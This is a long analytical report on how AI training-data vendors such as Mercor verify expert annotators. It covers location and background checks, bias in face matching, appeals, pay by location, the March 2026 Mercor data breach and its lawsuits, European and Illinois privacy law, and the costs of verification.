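The phone requirement is probably the easiest of these to meet, since an applicant can finish the identity check on someone else's phone. Giving up a privacy tool is harder. Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct* says that the company has blocked sign-ins through VPNs, proxies and other anonymising networks since 17 July 2026, and grants no individual exceptions "for any reason". A doctor hiding from a violent former partner would have to reveal her approximate location or give up the work. Others may break the rule without knowing it, because Apple turns on a privacy tool, iCloud Private Relay, by default for many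 paying customers. Mercor can pause their contracts, although most can probably restore them by turning the tool off and running a network check.

People who rent accounts may find the block easier to avoid. The Kenyan workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch all claimed they could get around Outlier's location checks with residential proxies like the one Felix used. Mercor forbids these too, but they are harder to recognise than a commercial VPN. If the workers' claims are true, a location check can exclude a cautious physician while letting through the account renters it is meant to stop.

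Other vendors restrict work by people who move abroad. Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024) assigns each worker on generative AI projects a "Primary Country" and allows work only from there. A worker who moves must show a valid government ID from the new country. A Spanish physicist who moves to Munich doesn't need a German residence permit and can't get a German identity card, so she might have to exchange her Spanish driving licence for a German one before she can resume work. Handshake's *Working on projects from outside the United States* requires contractors to work from the US or its territories unless they have written approval in advance.

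Living in the US isn't always enough to qualify for this work. Mercor accepts international students on F-1 visas only under specific conditions, according to its *Work Authorization and Tax Guidance for US-Based Talent*. Many doctoral students in American science departments hold this visa, and vendors recruit from those departments.

### The countries Mercor doesn't support

People living in these places can't register with Mercor, receive an offer or start a contract:

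| Region | Unsupported locations |
|---|---|
| Africa | Burkina Faso, Burundi, Cameroon, Cape Verde, Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Ethiopia, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Kenya, Lesotho, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Mali, Republic of the Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe, Seychelles, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
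| Asia, the Caucasus and the Middle East | Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bhutan, Cambodia, China, Georgia, Hong Kong, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Lebanon, Macao, Maldives, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Palestine, Syria, Tajikistan, Timor-Leste, Yemen |
| Europe | Andorra, Belarus, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Russia, Ukraine, with separate entries for Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk |
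| The Americas | Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Cuba, Dominica, Grenada, Haiti, Honduras, Nicaragua, Suriname, Venezuela |
| The Pacific | Fiji, Kiribati, Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Vanuatu |

Mercor says it works with experts in most countries, which is true but not by a wide margin. Its list of excluded places includes 80 of the 193 members of the United Nations. Roughly three billion people live in the excluded places, nearly half of them in China.

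Mercor attributes its list of unsupported locations to "operational and payment-processing limitations" and reviews it periodically. Payment problems don't obviously explain the whole list. It had 69 locations in January 2026, and Mercor has since added 17. In January, Mercor could pay people through Stripe or Wise in 11 of those 17, including Kenya, Pakistan and Hong Kong. Stripe and Wise may have changed their coverage since then. If they haven't, the reason must be operational, and Mercor doesn't explain what "operational" means.

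### Police certificates and criminal records

The seven-year address history determines which countries' records the screening companies search. Mercor won't shorten the history or remove a genuine residence, and doesn't reimburse contractors for documents they have to buy.

How hard it is to get a police certificate depends on where someone has lived. A Norwegian with an electronic ID can usually get one within hours. The guidance for Portugal lists current residence in the country among the requirements for applying to the criminal registry. The guidance for Greece says to apply at an office in Greece or through a phone number that works only in Greece. Suppose a radiologist worked in Athens for two years and then moved to Toronto. If the screening company accepts no alternative, she may have to fly back. A $1,000 ticket would cost her nine hours' pay at Mercor's stated average rate, before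 she knew whether she would pass the screening.

An applicant can also lose the job while waiting for a check. Of the two screening companies, Certn completes most checks within five to seven business days, and Zinc's times vary by country. Mercor can't speed up either company's checks, and a project that starts its contractors within hours may be full by the time a certificate arrives.

Serious offences such as fraud, insider trading or violent crime may disqualify an applicant. Mercor considers how long ago the offence happened, its relevance to the work and any evidence of rehabilitation. That seems sensible, because a recent fraud conviction is a reason to doubt someone's timesheets, while a fight 20 years ago has little bearing on a physicist's knowledge of superconductors. Two applicants with the same past could still get different results, because countries delete old convictions under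 different rules.

A check can also match an applicant to the record of someone with the same name. If one of 400 people called Ana Ruiz has a fraud conviction, a search by name alone could raise an alert for the other 399. A date of birth would clear nearly all of them, but news reports and court records often omit it. Mercor lets applicants dispute results with Certn or Zinc, but it withdraws related offers when a check fails, so a correction could come after the applicant has lost the offer.

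### Missing documents and changed names

Qualified people are more likely to have an identity document that has expired or that a vendor doesn't accept than to have none. The World Bank estimated from 2021 data that about 850 million people have no official identification, but roughly half are children. Few of the adults are likely to be licensed doctors, since medical schools and regulators normally ask for identification.

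Refugees are the clearest example of qualified people the checks can exclude. Mercor tells applicants that Persona accepts most government identification, but Mercor's guide doesn't mention refugee travel documents. A refugee could use a licence from her new country to pass the identity check and then fail the background check. If she fled four years ago, her address history includes the country she fled, and asking its police for a certificate could reveal where she is or endanger relatives. Mercor lets the screening company decide whether to make an exception.

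A changed name can cause problems when a check requires two records to match. Bulgaria, for example, asks people who have changed their name for legal proof before it issues a certificate. A transgender doctor whose degree is in a former name might have to disclose her transition to every vendor that checks the degree, and a woman who has divorced and remarried may need papers from both marriages to show that her diploma and passport belong to the same person.

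Degrees from universities that have closed or don't reply are a smaller problem today, because none of the vendors discussed earlier publishes a routine procedure for contacting universities. The problem would grow if buyers demanded such checks. A vendor could then reject an engineer with 15 years of experience because a war had destroyed her university's archive.

One partial remedy is the NIST identity standard's "trusted referees", trained staff who can judge cases that don't fit the usual process. A referee might accept an expired passport together with a residence permit and a call to the applicant's hospital. This takes more staff time than an automated refusal, and the referee could make mistakes, but the vendor would need a referee only for the exceptions.

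### How face checks treat different groups

Error rates in face matching vary with sex, age and ethnicity. In large tests NIST published in 2019, the rate at which software failed to recognise a genuine person usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three. The rate at which it wrongly matched two different people often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Many products made false matches more often for women than for men, and more often for people from Africa and East Asia than for people from Eastern Europe. Rates were also higher for the oldest and youngest people. Software has improved since then, so these figures are a better guide to the overall pattern than to the error rates of current products.

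Software directly excludes honest annotators when it fails to recognise them, and repeated checks widen the gap between groups with different error rates. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of one group and 3% of another, and each person takes it for five separate offers, about 5% of the first group and 14% of the second will be wrongly rejected at least once. Retries would reduce both figures, unless the cause is constant, such as a poor camera or an old ID photo.

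Mistaking one person for another excludes honest applicants only when a vendor searches for duplicate accounts. With 30,000 people enrolled and the earlier illustrative false-match rate of one in a million, the vendor would wrongly flag about 3% of honest newcomers. In a group with ten times that rate, it would wrongly flag 26%.

A 2024 study involving the US General Services Administration tested five commercial identity checks on 3,991 people. It found no differences between groups for two of the products, although one of these still wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine people. Another product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. Bias therefore varies by product, and a product that treats groups equally can still be inaccurate. Persona's customers choose their own settings, so a test of Persona wouldn't necessarily apply to Mercor's use of it.

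There is less published evidence on liveness checks alone. Mercor's prompts to turn the head left and right could be difficult for someone with a fused neck, and a blind applicant may struggle to keep her face in the frame. Mercor's guide describes no alternative for either of them beyond contacting support.

### Mistaken bans and appeals

Vendors also remove honest people after they have started work. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Scale AI's internal documents included a list of nearly 1,000 contractors described as "mistakenly banned". This is good evidence that the company makes such mistakes and sometimes recognises them. The error rate can't be calculated without knowing the number of correct bans. It would be about 50% if Scale banned 2,000 people in the same period, but about 2% if it banned 50,000.

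The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* alleges that Outlier closed hundreds of accounts without warning, explanation or appeal and kept the workers' pay. The petitioners don't have to prove that these workers followed the rules, and some may have broken them.

People who believe Outlier unfairly deactivated their accounts can email support, wait four days and then submit the ticket number through *Reddit Escalations*, the company's appeal form for users of the discussion site Reddit. A physician who doesn't use Reddit may never find the form. It also excludes problems with verification, so an expert whose document check failed has to go back to ordinary support.

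HumanSignal, which also hires people to label data, promises more clearly in *How we're different from other platforms* that workers it removes from a project can ask why and request a review. Under *How Disputes and Appeals Work*, the worker writes to support with any evidence, and a team replies with next steps. *How Disputes and Appeals Work* gives no deadline and doesn't specify whether the reviewers are independent of the people who made the decision.

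Mercor contractors can dispute a background check with the company that ran it and may be able to fix a network problem themselves. For suspected impersonation or AI misuse, Mercor lists penalties ranging from reduced pay to suspension, but its conduct policy doesn't mention an appeal process. Mercor tells contractors who are unexpectedly removed from a project to email support with the details.

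The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, entitles people who work through digital platforms to a written reason when a platform suspends their account, and to a reply within two weeks if they ask for a review. Whether a data vendor counts as a platform will depend on how it organises the work. Without a rule like this, an annotator can lose months of income to a mistaken ban, while the vendor loses little if it can easily replace them.

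### The dispute over pay by location

Vendors often pay different rates in different countries and check location to stop workers from claiming a higher rate. This has created a market in accounts, which AlgorithmWatch calls a "colonial model" because a European can collect money for lending their name while someone in Kenya does the work for a fraction of the pay. On this view, location checks preserve the pay gap that gives people a reason to evade them.

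The earlier calculation of when renting pays supports this view, but country bans also create demand for renting. A mathematician in Nairobi can't register with Mercor at any rate of pay. AlgorithmWatch suggests that its contacts were mostly Kenyan because Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, employed many people in Kenya until it left in March 2024. Its departure left people who had learned the work without a legitimate way to do it.

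Vendors give legal and security reasons for their location rules. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* bar people in countries under US export restrictions, naming Ukraine, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and state that some projects are limited to certain places. Handshake cites data security and legal compliance. Such reasons can justify keeping a project in one country, for example when a client's contract forbids sending its data abroad, but not paying less for the same project in another country where the vendor allows it. Sanctions explain only a few of the places on Mercor's list, which includes Fiji and Liechtenstein.

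Vendors point to local costs to explain the pay gap. *Equitable Pay for All*, an article from the data-labelling company Pareto AI, calls equal pay for equal work a good idea in theory but problematic in practice, because the same wage buys a comfortable life in one country and barely covers necessities in another. Pay by location is also common outside AI. On one large international job platform, workers' location accounts for over a third of the variation in pay, and differences in their occupations and characteristics don't explain the pattern.

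Vendors don't consistently set pay according to living costs. In October 2024 Scale AI advertised a writing job at up to $35 an hour in the US, £27 in Britain and 58 New Zealand dollars in New Zealand. These were almost the same amount at that month's exchange rates, although living costs differ among the three countries. Another Scale AI advertisement, which also gave the pay in rupees, offered mathematics experts up to $17. The jobs differ, so this doesn't prove unequal pay for equal work, but the similar rates in the three rich countries suggest that Scale also considered how little people elsewhere would accept.

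The critics have the better argument when two people produce work of the same quality for the same project, since the buyer gets the same value from both. But they don't discuss how their remedy could affect fraud. If a vendor paid American medical rates everywhere, a false medical degree would become much more profitable in poorer countries. The vendor might see less account renting but more credential fraud, so it would need reliable ways to check local licences before raising its rates.

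### What the exclusions may do to training data

If a vendor's doctors come from a few health systems, they may write rubrics as if local practice were universal. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a three-year-old with a fever. A doctor in Kampala would probably make a malaria test an essential criterion. A doctor who has always worked in Boston might reward advice about fluids and rest, and mention malaria only for a child who has recently travelled. Both rubrics could be reasonable locally, but a model trained only on the Boston one might give dangerous advice in Uganda.

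Mercor excludes Uganda, Kenya and Ethiopia, but not Nigeria, Ghana or Tanzania, so it can still recruit doctors who treat malaria every day. A vendor that accepts only people working in the US has fewer doctors with that experience, though it can hire a Ugandan doctor who has moved to Ohio. So the number of countries a vendor covers is an imperfect measure of the medical experience in its pool.

Some evidence suggests that models answer medical questions less accurately for places that contribute less data. AfriMed-QA, released in 2024, contains about 15,000 questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. In the tests published with it, models did clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on those from the American medical licensing exam. The gap might come from the models' pretraining text or from differences between the questions, rather than from annotator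 checks. No published study appears to have compared models trained with and without the experts whom such checks exclude.

Developers can recruit more widely, as OpenAI did when it built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries. A developer that expects many users in Uganda could ask its vendor how many of its doctors have practised there and, if none have, pay for individual exceptions to the checks.

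## What the checks reveal about workers and who can obtain it

An annotator who passes every check gives a vendor and its suppliers much of what an impostor would need to apply elsewhere in her name. This became a practical problem in March 2026, when attackers broke into Mercor's systems and downloaded personal data about some of its experts.

### What a verified annotator has handed over

The table lists Mercor's checks in the order an annotator goes through them. It combines the steps described earlier with information from Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) and the summary of data practices that Mercor gives its contractors.

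| What she provides | Who receives it | How long they may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Images of an identity document and video of her face | Persona, acting for Mercor | Face scans for up to three years after her last contact with Persona, other data for as long as Mercor instructs |
| Recorded interview and transcript | Mercor | No period given |
| Tax number and bank details | Mercor and payment companies | No period given |
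| Past addresses and any criminal record | Certn or Zinc, which report to Mercor | No period given, but Mercor reuses a cleared check for five years |
| Screen captures, on some projects | Mercor, according to plaintiffs | No period given |

Other vendors, including Outlier, collect similar material. micro1 keeps data for as long as it needs to provide its services.

Persona may also collect information that the annotator never provided. Depending on the checks a customer chooses, it can consult credit bureaus, utility companies, mobile operators and government registries, and may obtain her previous names, gender and marital status. Persona says it doesn't sell this data or use it to train AI.

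How long Persona keeps a face scan depends on the customer. It deletes all personal data from age checks immediately unless the customer asks it to keep some, but its terms for identity checks contain no such default. Persona's *Job Applicant Privacy Notice* sets a 90-day limit for its own applicants. Mercor's move to a new check at each offer weakens the three-year limit, because every check is a new contact with Persona. An annotator who passes her first check in 2026 and her last in 2031 could have a scan on file until 2034.

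Client companies can see an annotator's experience, skills, education and employment history on Mercor. Human contractors sometimes help Mercor assess interviews. Annotators can delete their accounts, including the interview, but not while they have an active contract, a pending payment or an unanswered offer. Deleting an account doesn't affect data that companies have already accessed.

Mercor's statements about AI training are hard to reconcile. The company promises in its *FAQ* on interviews not to use interview data to train AI models. It says in its summary of data practices that it trains internal recommendation models on contractors' data, and it rules out only the use of interviews to train outside models. Both statements could be true if the recommendation models don't learn from interviews, but contractors can't tell whether they do.

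### The breach of March 2026

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, open-source software that developers use to connect applications to AI services. Mercor's account of 25 June and the notice it sent to affected experts that day give this sequence:

1. Attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM that copied passwords and access keys from any system that installed them.
2. Mercor was using LiteLLM at the time, and the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March.
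3. The intruder downloaded data, including personal information about experts.

This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something many companies use rather than targeting each company separately. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor told Fortune it was one of thousands of victims.

By 2 April, Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It emailed experts about an incident in early April, but didn't tell individuals which of their data had been taken until 25 and 26 June, nearly three months after the intruder's access ended.

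In its June update, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It also said that no employee data was involved and that the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers have annotators work on the customers' own platforms. The copy of Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that Massachusetts published has a blank where each recipient's data types would appear.

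Plaintiffs describe something much larger. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page from one of the law firms suing Mercor, summarises the sizes in its complaint:

- about 211 GB of candidate records, such as résumés, contact details and Social Security numbers
- about 3 TB of interview recordings and identity-verification files, including government documents
- about 939 GB of source code and internal systems data

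These add up to a little over 4 TB, close to the total claimed by Lapsus$, the extortion group that claimed responsibility for targeting Mercor. The match is weak confirmation, because the complaint takes its sizes from public reporting, which may rest on the attackers' own claims, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. But Lapsus$ did post samples, and according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, TechCrunch reviewed videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI talking to contractors, along with material that referred to Slack data. The intruder therefore probably took at least some recordings.

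It is hard to tell from file sizes how many people were affected. For example, 3 TB would hold about 20,000 interviews of 20 minutes each at one megabit per second, a modest video quality, but about 5,000 at four megabits per second.

Lisa Gill alleged in a suit filed on 1 April that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That would be less than 1% of five million, so Gill's figure and Mercor's "very limited subset" could both be right. But many of the five million probably only registered and never gave Mercor a passport or tax number. Forty thousand would be 40% of the 100,000 professionals Mercor has claimed to have in its network. Gill filed her suit long before Mercor finished investigating, though, so her figure may be too high or too low.

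### The lawsuits and the clients

Contractors filed the first suits on 1 April in a federal court in California. Their claims include negligence, breach of an implied contract and unfair business practices, according to HR Dive. *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions by 23 April. Another suit, filed by five applicants and workers, also names LiteLLM and a second supplier, Delve.

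Some plaintiffs also allege that, before the data was stolen, Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, trained AI models on recorded interviews, and unlawfully passed background checks to partners. In Hausfeld's case, *Ananthula v. Mercor*, the plaintiffs also allege that Mercor built employment profiles that people couldn't see, correct or challenge. Even if a court decided that Mercor couldn't reasonably have stopped the LiteLLM attack, it would still have to consider whether Mercor was entitled to collect and share the data.

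Mercor responded that it "strongly" disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits" and complies with all relevant laws.

Arbitration may keep some of these disputes out of court. Mercor's agreement with workers sends disputes to JAMS, a private arbitration company, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients with claims against Mercor. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked a Texas judge in June to send a separate case to arbitration. If the same argument succeeded in the breach cases, contractors would probably have to bring claims individually, and the public might learn much less about what happened. Under Persona's policy, US residents also waive class actions, including those over face scans.

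Clients reacted quickly at first. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The clients had their own reason to worry, because Mercor's files could reveal how they train their models.

Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In July, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, also attributed the loss of Meta to the breach. Yet Mercor claimed in a June update that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". That can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if Meta increased its work despite the April suspension and left after the statement. The second seems unlikely.

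The breach doesn't appear to have done Mercor lasting commercial damage. In November it raised $750 million at twice its valuation of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody claimed that Mercor's customer base had more than doubled in a year to over 100 and that gross sales had reached an annual rate of $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. As of December 2026 the lawsuits appear unresolved, with no reported settlement or ruling on whether the main allegations are true.

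### Why a stolen face weakens later checks

Mercor now regularly changes the passwords and access keys for its systems. Its experts can't change their faces.

A thief who has both the document image and a video of its owner has both things that a face match compares. A recorded interview is especially useful because it shows the owner's face moving as they speak for 20 minutes. The thief can use it to make a synthetic video for an injection attack, which face matching does little to stop.

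A large collection of recordings also gives the thief many chances. Suppose he has files on 50 experts and only has to pass a liveness check that wrongly accepts 7% of attempts, about the limit NIST allows. If the attempts are independent, he has a 97% chance of opening at least one account. A better check would lower his chances, but he could also try several vendors.

He can then use the rest of the file. The recording includes the expert's voice, which he could use to defeat a phone check, and her account of her career, which he could study before a live interview. If she is a doctor, he will be able to find a genuine licence from her résumé. A breach at one vendor can therefore make the checks at every other vendor less reliable.

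Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, wrote on LinkedIn that Mercor had handed criminals "the keys to creating deepfakes of countless people". His company sells deepfake detection, so he has a commercial interest in the threat, but the mechanism he describes is sound. It is not known how often anyone has used it. Mercor has no evidence of fraud, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a vendor fooled by a synthetic face may never notice or may be unable to trace the face to this breach.

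Mercor offers experts 24 months of credit monitoring through TransUnion, which sends an alert when their credit file changes. This may detect a loan that someone else takes out in an expert's name, but it won't detect an annotation account opened in her name, because vendors don't normally report those accounts to credit bureaus.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to uniquely identify someone. European data protection authorities apply this to one-to-one matching as well as to database searches, so it covers selfie checks. A company needs a specific legal ground to use such data, most likely the person's explicit consent. It can keep only the data its purpose requires, and only for as long as necessary. The regulation can apply to American vendors that recruit people in the EU.

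Consent is a difficult legal basis for scanning annotators' faces, because it must be freely given. If refusing a scan means losing the contract, a regulator may decide that the annotator had no real choice. A vendor could strengthen its position by offering an alternative, such as having a trained agent examine the identity document on a video call. It can't easily claim that the law requires face scans, since none of the rules discussed earlier requires them.

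The GDPR's special protection for biometric data covers an interview recording only once software measures the face or voice in it to identify the person. But a thief may find the raw recording more valuable than the measurements, because he can use it to make a synthetic video. A vendor would therefore be wrong to protect its interviews less because it classifies them as ordinary video.

The Platform Work Directive adds stricter limits, and the deadline for writing it into national law has passed. It protects people who do platform work under any kind of contract, so independent annotators can benefit. The directive defines a platform as a company that organises individuals' paid work to provide a service at a client's request, at least partly online, and that uses automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. A vendor that uses AI to interview applicants,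 assigns tasks online and monitors workers' screens appears to meet this definition. The limits apply from recruitment onward and cover work performed in the EU, even if the vendor is based elsewhere.

The EU's Platform Work Directive bans platforms from using automated systems to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's. Its introductory text says one-to-one verification is still allowed if it complies with the GDPR. Mercor could therefore compare an annotator's selfie with her own passport. But it probably couldn't compare that selfie with every other annotator's face to check whether she already had an account, which is the obvious way to catch someone using two surnames. A vendor might argue that such a search looks for duplicates and doesn't establish who anyone is. Courts haven't settled this, and a vendor in the EU would be safer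 looking first for accounts that share bank details or devices.

The directive also bans automated systems from processing private conversations, inferring emotional states, or collecting personal data while someone isn't working or offering to work. Software that captures an annotator's whole screen could easily break the first rule by recording a personal message.

### What Illinois law requires

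Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company scans someone's face geometry or makes a voiceprint, it must give written notice and get written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data once the purpose for collecting it is complete or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Persona's three-year limit looks like an attempt to follow this rule. But a vendor may keep a scan for the full three years only if its purpose for the scan lasts that long, such as preventing fraud on an account still in use.

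People can sue under this act without proving that they lost money. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so a vendor that mishandled the scans of 1,000 Illinois residents could owe $1 million to $5 million. A 2024 amendment limits people to one recovery when a company scans them repeatedly by the same method, which considerably reduces the risk for vendors that repeat the check at each offer. Like the GDPR, the act treats photographs differently from measurements taken from them.

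A second Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyze video interviews to tell applicants about the AI, explain how it works and get their consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and instruct everyone who received a copy to delete it too. Mercor's warning that deletion doesn't extend to companies that already had access seems to conflict with that duty, at least if any of them received the video. The suit that names LiteLLM and Delve appears to be only the second in federal court to rely on this law, according to Bloomberg Law. However, the plaintiffs may have to show that Mercor was an employer offering positions based in Illinois, and the law doesn't expressly give applicants a right to sue.

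### Ways to hold less

Mercor's list of improvements since the breach includes software audits, tighter access and constant monitoring. It doesn't include keeping less data or deleting it sooner, which would reduce what a thief could take in another breach.

**Deletion after the check** is the simplest option. A vendor that enrols 1,000 annotators a week will hold about 156,000 face scans if it keeps each one for three years, and about 13,000 if it keeps each one for 90 days. If it deletes each scan as soon as the check finishes, an intruder with a week's access, about as long as Mercor's intruder had, could capture at most the 1,000 or so scans that arrive that week.

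The vendor would lose evidence by deleting the images. If Dr Ruiz complained six months later that someone had enrolled in her name, the vendor would have no picture of the impostor and no way to see how the check had failed. It could limit this loss by keeping the images until the developer has accepted the work and any appeal is over. After that, it could keep only the result, the date, a list of the checks that ran and a scrambled version of the document number, which would reveal a second account opened with the same passport. The scrambling needs a secret key, stored separately, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a thief's computer could otherwise try them all.

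The same approach would work for interviews. A vendor could compare the face in the recording with the verified portrait, keep the transcript and scores, and delete the video once the applicant can no longer appeal. After that, it could not compare that face with a later selfie without repeating the interview.

A third party that reports only pass or fail would keep identity documents and face images out of the vendor's systems. Mercor's arrangement with Persona doesn't guarantee this, because Persona processes the data on Mercor's instructions and Mercor decides how long it is kept. According to its *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona also offers a reusable identity, Persona Wallet, and is itself responsible for the Wallet data under data protection law. An annotator who used the same verified identity with five vendors could end up with fewer copies of her passport on file.

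But the third party then becomes a more valuable target. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan* that several victims of a breach of driver's licence information have sued IDScan, the company they believe is responsible. A vendor that receives only a "pass" can't find the third party's mistakes, and each company may blame the other when an impostor gets through. The contract should give the vendor independent test results and a right to audit. It could also require the third party to keep the evidence encrypted for a short period and release it only in a dispute.

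Developers can also use pass-or-fail reports, because they usually don't need an annotator's passport or interview. If the vendor gives each annotator a permanent code, the developer can find and remove all of one person's answers without knowing her name. But the developer would then need the vendor's help to contact or sue her, which could be a serious problem if the vendor is at fault or has gone out of business.

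With selective disclosure, a doctor could use a signed credential to show that she holds a current medical licence without revealing her address or date of birth. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets that support this around the end of 2026, which may make it more practical there. The doctor could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she is licensed without revealing even her name.

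The more a doctor hides from a vendor, the less the vendor can do later. Without her name or licence number, it can't check whether the medical board has since suspended her, and it can't sue her if she deliberately submits dangerous answers. It could still ban her if the proof includes a tag like those in personhood schemes. To identify her, it would need the credential's issuer to reveal her name under agreed conditions, so the issuer would have to keep a record that someone could steal or demand in court.

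Vendors need annotators' names to pay them, but they don't need face scans or interview recordings for that. The scans and recordings are better candidates for early deletion, because an annotator can't replace her face or voice if the files are stolen.

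## How much verification is worth paying for

Every check costs money, and most also delay the work and turn away some honest people. A buyer therefore has to decide which checks prevent enough harm to justify these drawbacks.

### What the checks cost

Many companies that run these checks publish their prices. *Simple, pay-as-you-go pricing*, the price list of the American background-check company Checkr, covers degrees, licences, past jobs and criminal records. *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison (2026 Update)* (2026), from Trust Swiftly, which sells identity checks, compares nearly 30 companies' prices for checking a document and a selfie. Most of the published prices are between $0.50 and $2. To verify a degree, the National Student Clearinghouse charged $19.95 in April 2024, plus any surcharge from the school. Qualification Check, which works across borders, lists a flat £49.

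| Check | List price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie, with Persona | $1.50 after the first 500 a month | Trust Swiftly |
| Document and selfie, advertised as meeting IAL2 | $4 | Trust Swiftly, for Proof.com |
| Meeting with a trusted referee | $25 | Trust Swiftly, for Proof.com |
| Professional licence | $12 | Checkr |
| One American degree | From $12.50 | Checkr |
| One British degree | From £14 | Hedd |
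| American work history | $12.50 (current job) to $50 (ten years) | Checkr |
| American criminal records | $29.99 to $89.99 | Checkr |
| Criminal record, degree and jobs outside the US | From $102 | Checkr |
| Half an hour of a dermatologist's time | $125 | Mercor's top rate, reported by Mint |

The last price is an estimate from annotators' pay, because vendors don't publish what they pay specialist interviewers.

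Large vendors can negotiate discounts, but small ones may pay much more per check. Persona's *Plans to meet any business challenge* lists its cheapest plan at a minimum of $250 a month for 12 months, so a vendor with only 100 applicants a year would pay at least $30 for each. Vendr, which helps companies buy software, reports that the median Persona customer pays $30,000 a year.

### The fee compared with pay and waiting time

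Suppose a vendor buys a document-and-selfie check for $1.50, a degree check for $19.95, a licence check for $12 and Checkr's mid-priced criminal search for $54.99. The total is $88.44, before any court or school fees. That is about 48 minutes' pay at Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour.

The package costs far more relative to pay for some jobs than for others. Fortune (2026) found Mercor advertising as little as $10 an hour for bilingual work, and at that rate the package would cost nearly nine hours' pay. Radiologists can earn up to $375 an hour, according to Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor, which pays ~$2M per day to ~30K experts*, a summary of a Financial Times article. At that rate, the package would cost 14 minutes' pay.

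The delay from a background check can cost more than the fee. Mercor tells contractors that most checks with Certn take five to seven business days, and contractors can't log hours until they pass. According to Fortune, some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. At $111 an hour, a week's wait postpones $1,110 of earnings for someone working 10 hours and $4,440 for someone working 40. An annotator may make up those hours later, but not if the project has ended or filled its places. Mercor's reuse of cleared checks therefore saves annotators more in earnings than it saves in fees.

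### An illustrative pool of 1,000 applicants

A low price doesn't make a check the best use of a buyer's money. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and the vendor's check passes 10% of impostors and refuses 3% of honest applicants:

- The vendor accepts about 927 people, 5 of them impostors.
- It refuses about 74 people, of whom some 29 are honest.
- If 4% of the honest account holders later rent out their accounts, someone else works on about 37 more accounts.

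About 42 accounts are then used by the wrong person. Halving the false acceptance rate removes two or three of them, while halving account renting removes about 18. The vendor would do better to improve its checks during work than to buy a more accurate check at enrolment.

Sending all 74 people who were refused to a $25 referee meeting would cost $1,850, or about $65 for each honest person among them. This is good value if the referees can tell who is honest. But if they wrongly accept 10% of the 45 refused impostors, they will nearly double the number of impostors in the pool.

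Different assumptions can reverse the order of priorities:

| Change to the example | Impostors admitted | Accounts rented out | Removed by halving false acceptance | Removed by halving renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 37 | 2.5 | 18 |
| Half of applicants are impostors | 50 | 19 | 25 | 10 |
| The check passes every impostor | 50 | 37 | 25 | 18 |
| Only 0.5% of honest holders rent | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

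The third change is more realistic than it may look. If the 50 impostors are real people who lie only about being doctors, a document-and-selfie check will pass practically all of them, because they use their own passports. A vendor in this position should check licences before it tries to prevent renting.

If the other rates stayed the same, impostors would have to make up about 28% of applicants for halving false acceptance to remove as many bad accounts as halving renting. The comparison also treats all bad accounts as equally harmful. If a typical impostor did more than seven times as much damage as a typical substitute, halving false acceptance would be better even in the original example.

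Checks that reduce renting cost money and flag some honest annotators. Suppose the vendor makes four unannounced face checks a month on each account. iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, charges between £0.20 and £0.91 per check, depending on the type and volume. At the top price, checking 927 accounts would cost about £3,400 a month. If owners who rent out their accounts miss 20% of checks and honest annotators miss 2%, as in the earlier illustration, the vendor would flag about 22 of the 37 rented accounts and 69 honest ones.

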